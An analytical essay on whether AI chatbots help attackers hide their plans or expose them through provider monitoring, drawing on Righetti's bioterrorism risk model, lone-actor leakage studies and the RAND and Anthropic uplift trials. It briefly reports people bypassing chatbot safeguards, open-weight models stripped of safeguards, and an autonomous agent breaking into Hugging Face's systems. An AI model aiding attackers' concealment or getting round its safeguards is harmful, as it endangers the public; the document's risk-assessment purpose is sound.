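# Whether AI helps attackers stay hidden or exposes them

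## The two effects to be weighed

Suppose someone planning an attack asks an AI chatbot how to avoid attracting attention. The answer may make the plan harder to notice, but the company behind the chatbot now has a record of the question, which may lead the police to the attacker. Access to AI can therefore help hide an attacker or expose them, and anyone judging the danger from a particular kind of attacker needs to know which effect is larger.

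Both effects occur in practice. In *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), the German broadcaster DW reports that members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram told Cambridge University researchers they used ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots, partly to improve their operational security. Their accounts are weak evidence that the chatbots' advice worked, but they do show that attackers seek it. The article also quotes an expert who told the British parliament that court filings increasingly contain suspects' chat logs.

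The magazine of ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, encourages supporters to use chatbots for research and propaganda but warns them against sharing sensitive information that could expose them, according to Small Wars Journal's *ISIS-K and AI* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Politico. A supporter who follows this warning reveals little to the company running the chatbot, but he also can't get advice tailored to his plan because he can't describe it.

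### What concealment consists of

Operational security, or concealment, is what an attacker does to keep others from noticing their plans, identity, purchases and helpers. Armies and companies practise it too. NIST's *operations security (OPSEC)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines it from their side as a process for denying adversaries information about capabilities and intentions by protecting evidence that is generally unclassified. An attacker has to protect such evidence because, although a purchase or a week off work reveals nothing by itself, somebody might put the pieces together.

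AI advice could affect three parts of an attacker's effort to stay hidden. One is evading surveillance, or keeping police, online platforms and bystanders from observing the preparations. Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, lived alone in a Montana cabin and carried out bombings for 17 years. The FBI identified him only after newspapers printed his 35,000-word manifesto and his brother recognized the writing.

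Another part is compartmentalizing, which means arranging a plan so that no single helper, account or supplier can reveal the whole of it. Most workers at the wartime uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a recent case in which workers, probably employed by a private Chinese technology company, posed as Americans on social media. Their internal reports discussed keeping accounts separate so that platforms would not detect the coordination. OpenAI knows this because the workers asked ChatGPT to edit the reports, which revealed the whole scheme to an American company. Anyone who wants tailored advice from a chatbot faces some version of this problem, because the advice gets better as the chatbot receives more of the plan.

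The remaining part is buying materials covertly. Some sellers make this harder for attackers. Many companies that make DNA to order, for example, try to detect suspicious customers. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) treats getting materials and working for months without detection as an obstacle separate from the laboratory work. He calls the AI capability that would lower this obstacle an "AI Ops Coach", a system that helps to design and carry out complex attack plans, including how to avoid law enforcement.

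Any activity that leaves a trace by which someone could notice the attacker is a detection surface. Good advice shrinks some of these surfaces. Asking for it adds one. (A search engine keeps records as well, but people type a few words into it, whereas they often explain to a chatbot what they want and why.)

The value of an AI model's advice to an attacker depends on its uplift, which *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines as the marginal advantage it gives a determined user over public documents, search engines and ordinary software. A chatbot that tells an attacker not to boast about the plan provides almost no uplift, because everybody knows this already. Adam Hadley, who directs the monitoring organization Tech Against Terrorism, concedes to DW that a determined person will eventually find most information, but says that models change the speed, ease and comprehensiveness. For concealment,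 uplift would have to come from similar advantages, such as spotting a mistake in a particular plan or immediately answering a question that would otherwise take a week of reading.

### Hosted and local models

Users reach a hosted model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, over the internet. The company that runs it on its own servers, called the provider, receives every request. An open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, are available to download, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. *Beyond the binary*, by the European think tank CFG, adds that users can modify such models to get around the safeguards their developers built in. When someone runs an open-weight model on hardware they control, it is a local model, and no provider receives the requests. Many companies also serve open-weight models over the internet, and these count as hosted because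 the provider receives the requests and can look at them.

Suppose the person in the opening example types the question into a hosted chatbot. The text goes to the provider's servers, along with details of the account and the connection. Whether the model answers or refuses, the provider has received the question and can store it. An automated system may flag the conversation for further review, and an employee may then read it. The company can close the account or make a referral, which is its own decision to report the user to the police or another authority. If the person instead asks a local model, which is stored and runs on their own computer, nobody else receives anything. Any record is on that computer, and the police will read it only if something else has already led them to it.

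*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), which deals with sexual abuse imagery, points out that developers of open-weight models can record who obtains a model but cannot monitor it after the download.

The same difference shows up in lawful work. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, was investigating how an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Its staff first sent the evidence to hosted models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff then finished the job on GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that this also kept the material from reaching any outside provider. An attacker who runs an open-weight model gets the same privacy.

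### Stopping an attack and explaining it afterwards

Interdiction means stopping an attacker before the harm occurs. Finding evidence afterwards is not interdiction, even if the evidence is the same chat log that could have been used to stop the attack. The evidence may lead to a conviction and may deter others, but it doesn't help the victims of that attack.

Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, examined 55 people who had planned or carried out terrorist attacks alone in Europe and North America. They considered whether attackers neglect concealment because they expect to die and so don't care what evidence is found later. They argue that such attackers still have every reason to hide their preparations, because an arrest beforehand would end the plan. A log that surfaces only in court therefore does nothing to hinder an attacker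 who expects to die.

Using conversations with a hosted model to stop an attack also requires more to go right than using them as evidence in a trial, for which the text only has to survive somewhere. Before the day of the attack, the provider has to flag the conversation, a reviewer has to understand it, someone has to decide to refer it to the police, and the police have to find the person and act. The Canadian province of British Columbia plans to sue OpenAI over the referral step, for failing to report violent ChatGPT activity by an 18-year-old who committed a school shooting in February 2026, DW reports.

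Banning an attacker's account also does not necessarily stop the attacker. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, which describes the company's investigating team, says that the team bans accounts to cut off access to Claude and shares what it learns with governments "when relevant". An attacker who loses an account still has the plan and any materials he bought. The difference matters less with repeat offenders, because evidence from a first attack can prevent a second, and a ban that sets a fraud ring back a week spares some victims.

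### The question and the quantities

The assessor's question is whether access to a model raises or lowers this attacker's chance of acting before someone stops them. "Escape" here means getting as far as the attack. Whether the attacker gets away afterwards is a separate matter. An answer needs four quantities:

- *a*, the chance of escape without AI, when the attacker has search engines and everything else that is ordinarily available;
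- *b*, the chance of escape with AI advice, if no provider were watching;
- *d*, the chance that a provider notices an attacker who would otherwise have escaped, and that someone acts in time;
- *h*, the share of AI-using attackers of this type who use hosted models.

Suppose an attacker escapes with probability *a* without AI advice and *b* with it, and providers of hosted models stop a fraction *d* of the attackers who would otherwise escape. An attacker using a hosted model then escapes with probability *b* × (1 − *d*), and the model has helped if this is larger than *a*. If a share *h* of attackers use hosted models and the rest use local ones, the average probability of escape is *b* × (1 − *h* × *d*), on the simplifying assumption that local models give equally good advice. As a hypothetical example, advice might raise the chance of escape from 50% to 60%. If every attacker uses a hosted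 model, providers have to stop one in six of those who would otherwise escape to cancel the benefit. If half of the attackers use local models, providers have to stop one in three of the hosted-model users who would otherwise escape.

*d* should exclude people whom others were about to report anyway. A provider may be good at noticing careless users, but relatives and neighbours may be about to report many of the same people. *d* should also cover more than questions about concealment, because a user may reveal the plan while asking for something else, as the workers who wanted their reports edited did. *b* need not be larger than *a*, since bad advice that an attacker trusts could lower *b*.

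### Four kinds of attacker

Each of these quantities varies between attackers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that uplift differs between lone actors, organized groups, insiders and states, and that evaluators should report it separately for each. The chance that a provider notices also differs and should be reported the same way. Four types cover most of the attackers an assessor will meet.

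The impulsive lone individual has a grievance, little patience and little care for concealment. Such a person may still plan an attack. Schuurman and colleagues found that 71% of their cases had at least a rudimentary plan, and only 11% decided on violence spontaneously. Most lone attackers are careless about concealment and tend to tell people what they plan. Leiden Security and Global Affairs, a university blog, attributes this to amateurism, inexperience and, perhaps above all, a desire for recognition. A chatbot could help with the inexperience, but it is much less clear that it could do anything about the desire for recognition. A person who cannot keep a plan from friends will probably not keep it from a chatbot either.

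Kaczynski belongs to the second type, the patient lone individual with technical training. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, fits at least in his patience. Such people are rare, but Schuurman and colleagues warn that lone attackers who invest in concealment are among the most dangerous and may be the hardest to find. Some are insiders, who can get past checks that would stop a stranger. One example is Bruce Ivins, the US Army scientist whom investigators suspected of sending the 2001 anthrax letters. People of this type already have a good chance of escape, so advice cannot improve it much, but a long technical project gives them many occasions to ask a chatbot something revealing. Here, "lone" means one person. Righetti counts groups of up to five as "lone wolves", which makes sense when assessing laboratory skill, but concealment is harder when a second person could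 reveal the plan.

Criminal groups and terrorist organizations such as Boko Haram belong together here because both have to recruit, pay people and communicate. In an earlier count of 476 terrorist incidents in the United States, cited by Schuurman and colleagues, groups carried out three times as many preparatory acts as lone attackers. Each act is a chance for someone to notice. One careless member can also expose the rest. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance-scam network, very likely in Cambodia, in which individual workers asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, found that since early 2024 talk of "dark AI" services, sold to criminals as free of safeguards, has largely given way to talk of bypassing the safeguards on mainstream models. This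 suggests that a high share of criminal AI use is on hosted models, at least among people who post on such forums, though what people discuss is an imperfect guide to what they use.

A state service, meaning an intelligence agency, a police force or a military unit, has trained staff and need not fear arrest at home, but it can lose its cover. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that states may gain less from AI in relative terms because they are already capable, but that even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms because they can combine it with specialists and equipment. States can also easily run their own models, but this does not always keep them hidden. In the February report, OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose colleagues worked mainly with local models in a covert influence operation with at least hundreds of staff. In mid-October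 2025, this user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The paperwork gave OpenAI a view of the whole operation, but the campaign was already running by then.

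## Finding the steps at which attackers get caught

Advice on concealment helps an attacker only if somebody would otherwise have noticed the plan and stopped it. Many plans end for other reasons, such as the attacker losing interest or failing to make the weapon work. An assessor therefore has to find out where attackers of a given type fail before estimating how an AI model changes their chances of success.

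An analyst can divide an attack into steps and estimate what share of the attackers who reach each step get past it. If a quarter get past a step, removing the obstacle completely would quadruple the number who succeed, but if nine in ten already get past, it would add only 11%. Concealment is a bottleneck when removing it as an obstacle would increase the number who succeed much more than removing the obstacles at other steps.

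### Righetti's model

Righetti works through the steps of one kind of attack in his 2025 report for GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy. He estimates the probability that a lone attacker or very small group will make a known virus and use it to cause an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. Nobody is known to have done this, so he can't count past successes and instead multiplies six parameters, which he estimates from historical cases, interviews and surveys of experts and forecasters.

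He starts with the number of people who have a given education and enough money for the equipment. Laboratory success is the share of them who could make the virus in a working laboratory if they didn't have to avoid the police. Operational success is the share of those who would also succeed in the real world. Radicalization is the share who would try in a given year. Escalation is the chance that a released virus kills 10,000 people, and damage is the average number of deaths if it does.

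| Parameter | Laboratory-biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Radicalization, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Escalation | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Damage, in deaths | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

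Multiplying the first five rows within each group and adding the results gives a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic per year. Righetti's 90% range is wide, from 0.02% to 1.4%, largely because nobody knows how many biologists would want to do this. The PhDs account for about three quarters of the total risk, although they make up less than 0.1% of the people in the model.

Removing the laboratory obstacle would multiply a graduate's chance of success by 100, while removing the operational obstacles would multiply it by about four. For someone with a PhD, the factors are 5 and 1.5. The laboratory is therefore the main obstacle for both, and many of the experts Righetti interviewed also thought the operational obstacles were much easier to overcome.

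Attackers are also limited by their persistence, which he builds into the laboratory figures. He estimates that, of the attackers who put in at least a month of work, 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. An attacker who gives up after two months may have left plenty of traces, but finding them no longer matters much.

### What operational success covers

Righetti lists four operational obstacles. He rates getting the hazardous genetic material as medium in difficulty, avoiding the police and releasing the virus as low to medium, and equipping a sterile laboratory as low. His interviewees disagreed about how hard it is to avoid the police. Some pointed out that authorities have found and closed illegal laboratories. Others thought oversight was weak, and the best-known case tends to support them. An illegal laboratory in Reedley, California, was discovered because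 of a breach of building regulations, not because anyone suspected what was inside.

Concealment is only part of this. An attacker who buys everything unnoticed and then contaminates the cultures has failed operationally, but nobody has caught him. The chance of operational success will therefore usually be lower than *a*, the chance of escape without AI, because success also requires the attacker to do several practical things correctly.

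In his simplest estimate, Righetti treats the four obstacles as independent and gives each a 30% chance of defeating the attacker, which leaves the attacker about a 25% chance of getting past all four (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Two of the obstacles, getting controlled material and avoiding the police, are mainly matters of concealment. Perfect concealment would roughly double the attacker's chance, to 49%, if the other two obstacles stayed as they were. Removing all four would quadruple it.

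The calculation shows how quickly moderate obstacles add up, but not much else. The 30% failure rate is the highest in the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, an engineering method for predicting how often workers make mistakes, and is meant for new and complex tasks. Righetti applies it even to the step he rates as easy. We also can't learn much about how hard the police are looking from a worker's error rate. The steps are unlikely to be independent, because a careful person tends to be careful at all of them. If the same people failed at every step, 70% would get through instead of 25%.

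### Attempts to get unconventional weapons

Real cases avoid some of these problems. A database of violent groups and individuals, which Righetti consulted in 2024, records 581 attempts to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, of which 263 (45%) succeeded. The success rate was lower for individuals (21 of 82, or 26%), for attempts to get biological agents (26 of 130, or 20%), and for individuals seeking biological agents (10 of 48, or 21%). In an older review by the historian Seth Carus, eight of 14 terrorists interested in biological weapons succeeded.

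These figures suggest that individuals usually fail to get such weapons, but they don't show why, because someone who never found a supplier is counted the same as someone whose supplier called the police. Righetti adds that databases probably miss many failed attempts, which would make the true success rate lower, but that ordinary biological equipment may be easier to buy than closely watched substances such as sarin. To isolate the role of concealment, an assessor would have to record how each of the 38 individual failures with biological agents ended.

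### Attackers who tell others

Studies of leakage, in which attackers reveal their intentions to others beforehand, are more relevant to concealment. Righetti cites three. In one, 21% of lone attackers shared details of the plan; in another, 26% disclosed specific intentions; in the third, by Hamm and Spaaij (2015), 76% leaked in some way. The numbers differ mainly because researchers count different things. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide* distinguishes a narrow definition, communication about an intended offence, from a broad one that also includes signs of preparation or a visible interest in earlier offences. Under the broad definition, people who might disapprove must be able to notice the behaviour early enough for someone to intervene.

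The 26% comes from Schuurman and colleagues, and the share depends heavily on the definition, even within their sample of 55 attackers. They found that 86% of the attackers told others about their extremist convictions, 58% gave the impression of being involved in something suspicious and possibly violent, and a third spoke of wanting to carry out some unspecified attack. Only 26% revealed something as specific as whom they meant to kill.

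The 21% figure needs a correction. *Analysing the Processes of Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues, 2016) covers 120 perpetrators from 30 European countries and reports leakage in 46% of them. It divides the leakage into ideology only (35%), some sign of an intention to act (44%) and details of the attack (21%). These add up to 100%, so they are almost certainly shares of the people who leaked. If so, about 10% of all the perpetrators shared details of the attack.

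Righetti reasons that if people who reveal their plans fail, at most 74% to 80% of attackers can succeed. The corrected figure would raise this ceiling to 90%, while the 76% from Hamm and Spaaij would lower it to 24%. Because the ceiling depends so heavily on what counts as leakage, this method does not narrow the estimate much.

It also equates a leak with an arrest. Only 26% of the people in Schuurman and colleagues' sample took measures to keep the plot secret, yet 74% carried out an attack. The authorities already suspected 27% of the sample of involvement in terrorism during the preparations. Ellis and colleagues found a similar rate, with 72 attacks from 98 plots. Both samples probably overstate the completion rate, because plots that the police break up early often never become public, and Schuurman and colleagues chose their cases partly for the amount of information available. Still,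 many careless people clearly carried out attacks.

Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026), in *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, for example, applied a standard checklist for assessing potential terrorists to the man who killed 11 worshippers at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018, and found 72% of the warning signs. They assessed him after the attack, when such signs are much easier to recognize. *What Do Closed Source Data Tell Us About Lone Actor Terrorist Behavior?*, which uses unpublished British data, found that the vast majority of lone attackers showed signs of grievance, growing intent and planning before the attack or arrest, so the pattern doesn't seem to be an artifact of press coverage.

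An assessor can use leakage data to measure how many chances other people get to notice an attacker, but not how often they use those chances. For careless attackers, how often people use them may matter more.

### Time to arrest

Righetti also cites a 2015 study by Smith and colleagues, who measured the time from an attacker's first preparatory act to arrest. Lone attackers averaged 1,900 days, or more than five years, and 80% of them lasted over a year. Members of terrorist groups averaged 370 days, and half of them lasted over a year.

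If the risk of arrest were constant, a person with an 80% chance of avoiding arrest for a year would have about a 95% chance of avoiding it for three months and an 89% chance for six. A group member's chances would be 84% and 71%. On these numbers, a virus project of several months would usually finish before the police made an arrest.

But the risk is surely not constant. Righetti points out that it is unclear how much illegal activity the attackers carried out during those years. Someone who bought one suspicious item and then waited four years gave the police little to find, while an attacker assembling a laboratory would be much busier. An arrest can also come after the attack, so a long interval may include the event that interdiction should have prevented. The comparison between lone attackers and groups is more useful than the averages because it supports the common-sense view that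 accomplices make concealment harder.

Righetti's remaining comparisons are even looser. Of 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War, two injured the target (6%), while 18 of 23 sophisticated heists succeeded (78%). Presidents have unusually good protection, and people tend to write about the heists that worked. He uses the two figures as lower and upper limits.

### The estimates and their labels

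From this, Righetti puts the operational success rate of novices in general at around 20%, with a range from 10% to 60%. He then raises it, because his model uses the rate among people who have already succeeded in the laboratory. He uses 65% for PhDs, partly because a professional biologist has a believable reason to order biological supplies. His tables list 26% for everyone else, with a range from 10% to 70%.

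Righetti's summary tables label these numbers as the share who "would still be caught" or stopped, but he uses them as the share who succeed. He starts with 33,000 PhDs who could make a virus, applies the 65%, and is left with 22,000 who could also carry out the operation. Taken literally, the label would mean that professional biologists get caught more than twice as often as novices, which is the opposite of what he argues.

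The value for non-PhDs also varies. It is 26% in the body's tables and 33% in the executive summary, where the PhD figure is 67%. In the text, Righetti says he raises the novice rate to 50%. His head-count for graduates falls from 250,000 to 100,000 at this step, which implies 40%. The best value to use is 26% because it comes closest to reproducing his headline results, but the difference between 26% and 50% matters once AI is added to the model.

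### Why laboratory success predicts concealment

Very few novices could make a virus. Those who could would be unusually able or patient, and such people are probably also better at staying unnoticed.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose one graduate in ten is capable and careful, with a 5% chance of making the virus and a 60% chance of getting through the operational steps. For the other nine, the chances are 0.5% and 15%. The average operational success rate across all graduates is then about 20%. Among those who succeed in the laboratory, it is 39%, because the capable and careful graduates make up just over half of that group.

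Ellis and colleagues offer some evidence that more competent attackers are also better at staying hidden. Authorities prevented 18% of the attacks planned by people with military training or experience and 36% of those planned by people without it. Ellis and colleagues suggest that training may have helped the attackers avoid detection, but they don't claim to have established the cause. People with military training may instead have preferred weapons that need less preparation.

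Some of the 11 experts and forecasters who reviewed Righetti's model were not persuaded. One wrote that "the person who handles the science may be terrible at operational security issues". Another found the two kinds of success too intertwined to separate. Righetti accepts that if people mostly succeed in the laboratory through luck, their success is no evidence of how well they can stay hidden. Patience probably helps with both tasks, but there is no obvious reason why laboratory skill would make someone discreet.

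### The AI Ops Coach and footnote 23

Righetti then considers what happens when AI improves, with a main scenario in which an AI system crosses two thresholds. As a "Lab Coach", it raises the share of graduates who can make a virus from 1% to 11%. As an "Ops Coach", it lets graduates design, within two weeks, an attack plan that a panel of US national-security judges rates 7 out of 9, or "satisfactory". The scale comes from a planning study by RAND (2024), a US research organization.

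This threshold is a weak test of concealment. An Ops Coach is supposed to help attackers avoid the police, but Righetti's list of what the judges should score includes only the choice of virus, how to obtain the genetic material and how to release it. A system could therefore pass without giving any useful advice on staying hidden, except about purchases. The judges would also be scoring a written plan, which a nervous amateur would still have to carry out for months without a mistake.

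In the scenario, the operational success rates stay at 65% and 26% after the threshold is crossed, even though Righetti reclassifies acquiring materials from a medium step to an easy one. Righetti explains why in footnote 23. Without AI, only exceptional novices get through the laboratory, and they are also good at operations. With AI, less exceptional people also get through, which lowers the average operational skill. Righetti assumes that this loss roughly cancels the gain from the Ops Coach.

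We can test this with the hypothetical graduates. Suppose AI adds ten percentage points to everyone's chance in the laboratory, so that the careful tenth have a 15% chance and the rest 10.5%. Overall laboratory success rises to 11%, as in Righetti's scenario. The careful people are now only 14% of those who succeed there, and the operational rate falls from 39% to 21%. Even if the Ops Coach made the careful people certain to succeed operationally, it would still have to raise everyone else's chance from 15% to 29% to bring the rate back to 39%.

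So in this example, assuming no change amounts to assuming a large benefit from AI advice. In Righetti's own model, the size of that benefit depends on which of his figures we use. If AI removed the whole advantage that selected novices have over novices in general, the selected novices' rate would fall to 20%. Advice would then have to multiply it by 1.3 to restore the 26% in his tables, or by 2.5 to restore the 50% in his text. Multiplying it by 1.3 seems achievable, but 2.5 would be remarkable for a chatbot, since advice can remove only some of the operational obstacles.

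The footnote also leaves out how long the project takes. The median answers in Righetti's survey imply that, without AI, people who work for at least a year account for 63% of the graduates' successes, but his Lab Coach threshold requires success within three months. A shorter project leaves less time for the attacker to be caught, which should raise operational success even if the AI gives no advice on concealment. This works against the selection effect, and there is no reason to expect the various influences to cancel out.

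The choice of rate matters more with AI than without it. At present, replacing 26% with 50% for everyone except the PhDs raises the annual chance of an epidemic only from 0.15% to 0.19%, because so few of these people can make a virus. In the AI scenario, where Righetti also assumes that more people would try, the same change raises it from about 1.1% to 2.0%. Lowering the rate to 20% instead would give 0.9%. An error of this size is small compared with the other uncertainties in the model. But concealment, which hardly matters for novices today, could become an important obstacle for them if AI made the laboratory work easier.

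Righetti holds operational success constant, so the sevenfold increase in risk comes entirely from better laboratory work and a greater willingness to try. It should not be used as evidence that AI helps attackers hide.

### Where concealment matters more, and where it matters less

The virus project is only one kind of attack, and how much concealment matters depends heavily on how long the attacker has to stay unnoticed. If others have a 1% chance of discovering an attacker on any given day, the attacker has a 97% chance of lasting three days, a 40% chance of lasting 90 days and a 7% chance of lasting 270. If advice halves the daily risk, the chance of lasting three days barely changes, but the chance of lasting 90 days rises to 64%, and the chance of lasting 270 nearly quadruples to 26%.

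Cyber intruders often need to stay hidden for a long time. A bomber needs concealment until the bomb goes off, but a spy who has broken into a network usually still has to find the valuable data and copy it, and defenders who notice him can shut him out. In the SolarWinds intrusion of 2020, which the US government attributed to Russian intelligence, the attackers reached their victims through a software company's updates from March onwards and kept their access until a security firm discovered them in December. Concealment is a bottleneck throughout such an operation. It matters less in a quick theft, or in extortion, where the attackers eventually announce themselves.

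Impulsive violence is at the other end. Ellis and colleagues found that 92% of plots with knives and similar weapons led to an attack, as did all of the identified firearms plots, but only 45% of those with explosives. The numbers are small, with perhaps a dozen cases for blades, and a would-be gunman arrested before he has a gun may not be counted as a firearms case. But the gap is wide, and they plausibly attribute it to the difficulty of acquiring and making explosives without detection, whereas a knife or gun attack needs less planning and gives the police fewer opportunities to intervene. Knife and gun attacks therefore involve few steps that a chatbot's advice could help conceal.

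Explosives plots can also fail through both poor concealment and poor technique. Of the 21 attackers who had downloaded training manuals, ten launched attacks with explosives, and the authorities thwarted most of the others. Only one of the ten bombings directly killed anyone. Better concealment might have let more of the 21 carry out their attacks, but most of their bombs would probably still have killed nobody.

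Attacks that need little concealment are often less deadly, though not always. *Trends and characteristics of terrorist attacks using edged weapons over five decades* found that most edged-weapon attacks caused only one or two casualties. In Ellis and colleagues' data, however, firearms attacks killed 6.65 people on average, though Breivik's shootings raise that figure. In the same data, 38% of the firearms were legally owned, and a person who already has a gun may be able to skip the purchase that would otherwise have exposed him.

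The table below applies this to the four types of attacker. The evidence is best for lone attackers. For groups, it consists mainly of their shorter time to arrest and larger number of preparatory acts. The entry for states is a judgement based on how long their covert operations tend to last.

| Attacker | Step that most often exposes them | Is concealment the bottleneck? |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsive lone individual | Telling other people what they intend | Rarely, because there is little preparation to hide |
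| Patient lone individual with technical training | Getting materials that sellers or authorities watch | Partly, but the technical work is usually harder |
| Criminal or terrorist group | Communicating with members and relying on them | Often |
| State service | Staying active for months where others are watching | Usually, in covert operations |

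## Measuring how much models help with concealment

A model improves an attacker's chance of escape only if it helps them do something they would not have managed without it. To measure this, researchers have to compare people who have the model with similar people who don't. The difference between the two groups' chances of escape, before anyone at the provider reads the conversations, is the gap between *a* and *b*.

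### What a fair comparison needs

In a fair trial, researchers randomly assign people of similar skill to work with or without the model. Both groups get the same task, the same time and everything else an attacker would normally have, including a search engine, and the graders don't know who had the model. Small departures from this design can make the result harder to interpret. When Anthropic tested how well biologists wrote virology protocols with different Claude models, every participant had 16 hours, but some groups could spread them over four days and others over three. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that reports its tests of the model, Anthropic acknowledges that this may account for some of the differences.

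The measured effect also depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares its models with the tools available in 2023, which is a reasonable way to measure how much AI has added since then. Someone deciding whether one new model is dangerous would want to give the control group older models too, because real attackers already have them.

Concealment works only if nobody notices, and a person grading a written plan can't observe that. Researchers could get closer with a harmless exercise in which volunteers make some preparations while professional investigators try to find them. By the standard calculation, such a trial would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who escape detection. None of the trials described below comes near that size, and none measured whether people escaped detection.

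An expert can judge whether a model's advice is sensible, but that doesn't show how much the advice helps an attacker, who may have known it already or been able to find it with a search engine. People are also easily impressed by advice outside their own subject. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview independently concluded that it helps most where the user knows least, but one of them pointed out that users may simply be worse at spotting errors there. This is a particular problem with concealment, because an attacker may not discover that the advice was wrong until they are caught.

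### General advice, tailored plans and delegated work

General advice, such as not boasting about the plan, is the same for everybody, and a model adds little to it beyond convenience.

To get a tailored plan, the user describes what they intend to do, where they live and who might notice, and the model points out weaknesses. The model does what a knowledgeable accomplice would otherwise do, and most lone attackers don't have one.

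When an attacker delegates work to a model, the model does part of the concealment itself, for instance by altering software so that security products no longer recognize it. The attacker doesn't have to understand advice or remember to follow it.

Each kind of help needs a different test. A quiz can show whether a model knows the general advice, but testing a tailored plan requires a trial with people. Work delegated to the model is the easiest to test when it happens on a computer, because a security product either raises an alarm or doesn't. This is one reason the evidence on hiding software is much better than that on hiding people.

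### The RAND study

The best-known trial of attack planning is now mainly of historical interest, because it used chatbots from the summer of 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes this RAND trial, in which 12 teams of three researchers posed as attackers in four scenarios, ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two unnamed chatbots. The teams had seven weeks to write an operational plan, with at most 80 hours of work per person.

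Four biologists and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The biologists judged biological feasibility, the security experts judged operational feasibility, and all could revise their scores after a discussion. RAND combined the two scores into a "viability" score by multiplying them and taking the square root. This penalizes lopsided plans, so a plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets 2.2, while one with two 3s gets 3.

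Average viability was 3.52 for the teams with only the internet and 3.30 for those with a chatbot. The difference of 0.22 points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and no team wrote a satisfactory plan. However, the study had so few teams that it could detect only a large effect. Its published figures imply a 95% range from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better with a chatbot, so a modest benefit is still possible.

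The operational score comes closest to measuring concealment. Teams with only the internet averaged 3.06, those with chatbot A 3.94 and those with chatbot B 2.81. Chatbot A's advantage is not statistically significant (p = 0.14), and better concealment probably doesn't explain it. One team using chatbot A did well because it outsourced the acquisition of the biological agent and spent the time on the rest of the plan. Another got the biology badly wrong and then concentrated on operations. The graders didn't score concealment separately, so nobody knows which of these plans would have escaped notice.

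Mouton and colleagues also read the chat logs. In one conversation, a chatbot offered a cover story for buying a dangerous bacterium, and in another, a chatbot listed ways to evade restrictions on drones. The researchers judged that such answers generally matched what was already on the internet, and one of the drone suggestions was apparently a mistake.

A team's members mattered more than its tools. Three extra teams, all with a chatbot, took part in one of the scenarios. The team whose members were skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards scored 5.24, the highest of all 15, though fewer experts graded it and it did not go through the discussion that lowered other teams' scores. It apparently succeeded by reading scientific papers carefully. The other two teams, which had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or chatbots, scored 2.12 and 1.25.

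When RAND announced the result, it said that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh (2024) objected that this may overstate the finding, because the study tested people's ability to write a plan. The same objection applies to concealment.

### Trials with later models

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed the other early trials and likewise found no clear uplift in any that used the internet as a baseline. The largest, which OpenAI ran with GPT-4, had 100 participants, half of them biologists with PhDs.

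Newer models helped more. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans contained substantially fewer errors serious enough to make the plan fail. Anthropic attributes the difference from RAND's result to two years of progress in AI.

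That is surely part of the explanation, but Anthropic had also removed the model's safeguards, while RAND's teams kept running into refusals and some went back to Google. Anthropic's result therefore applies to an attacker who has bypassed the safeguards or has an equally capable local model without any. An ordinary user of a hosted model would get less help.

Acquisition depends more on concealment than laboratory work does, because a buyer has to avoid alarming sellers. But a plan can score well on acquisition because it names the right equipment, and Anthropic published no separate result for avoiding notice.

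The 2026 trials of Mythos Preview also did not measure whether anyone would have noticed the attackers. In one, twelve biologists who used the model to write a protocol for recovering a virus made an average of 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18, significantly fewer than a control group with only the internet. In the other, ten biologists used it to plan a biological catastrophe, and graders found no plan that both depended heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed.

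The September 2026 system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, comments most directly on concealment. Anthropic reports that its expert testers found the model very strong at "operational tradecraft, and logistics". This finding can't establish uplift, because the experts had no control group and didn't score tradecraft separately. Anthropic also asked some of its research fellows, who have scientific training, to plan an attack with the model. Graders found their plans only marginally feasible, partly because of operational gaps. Perhaps the model gives good operational answers to people who know what to ask.

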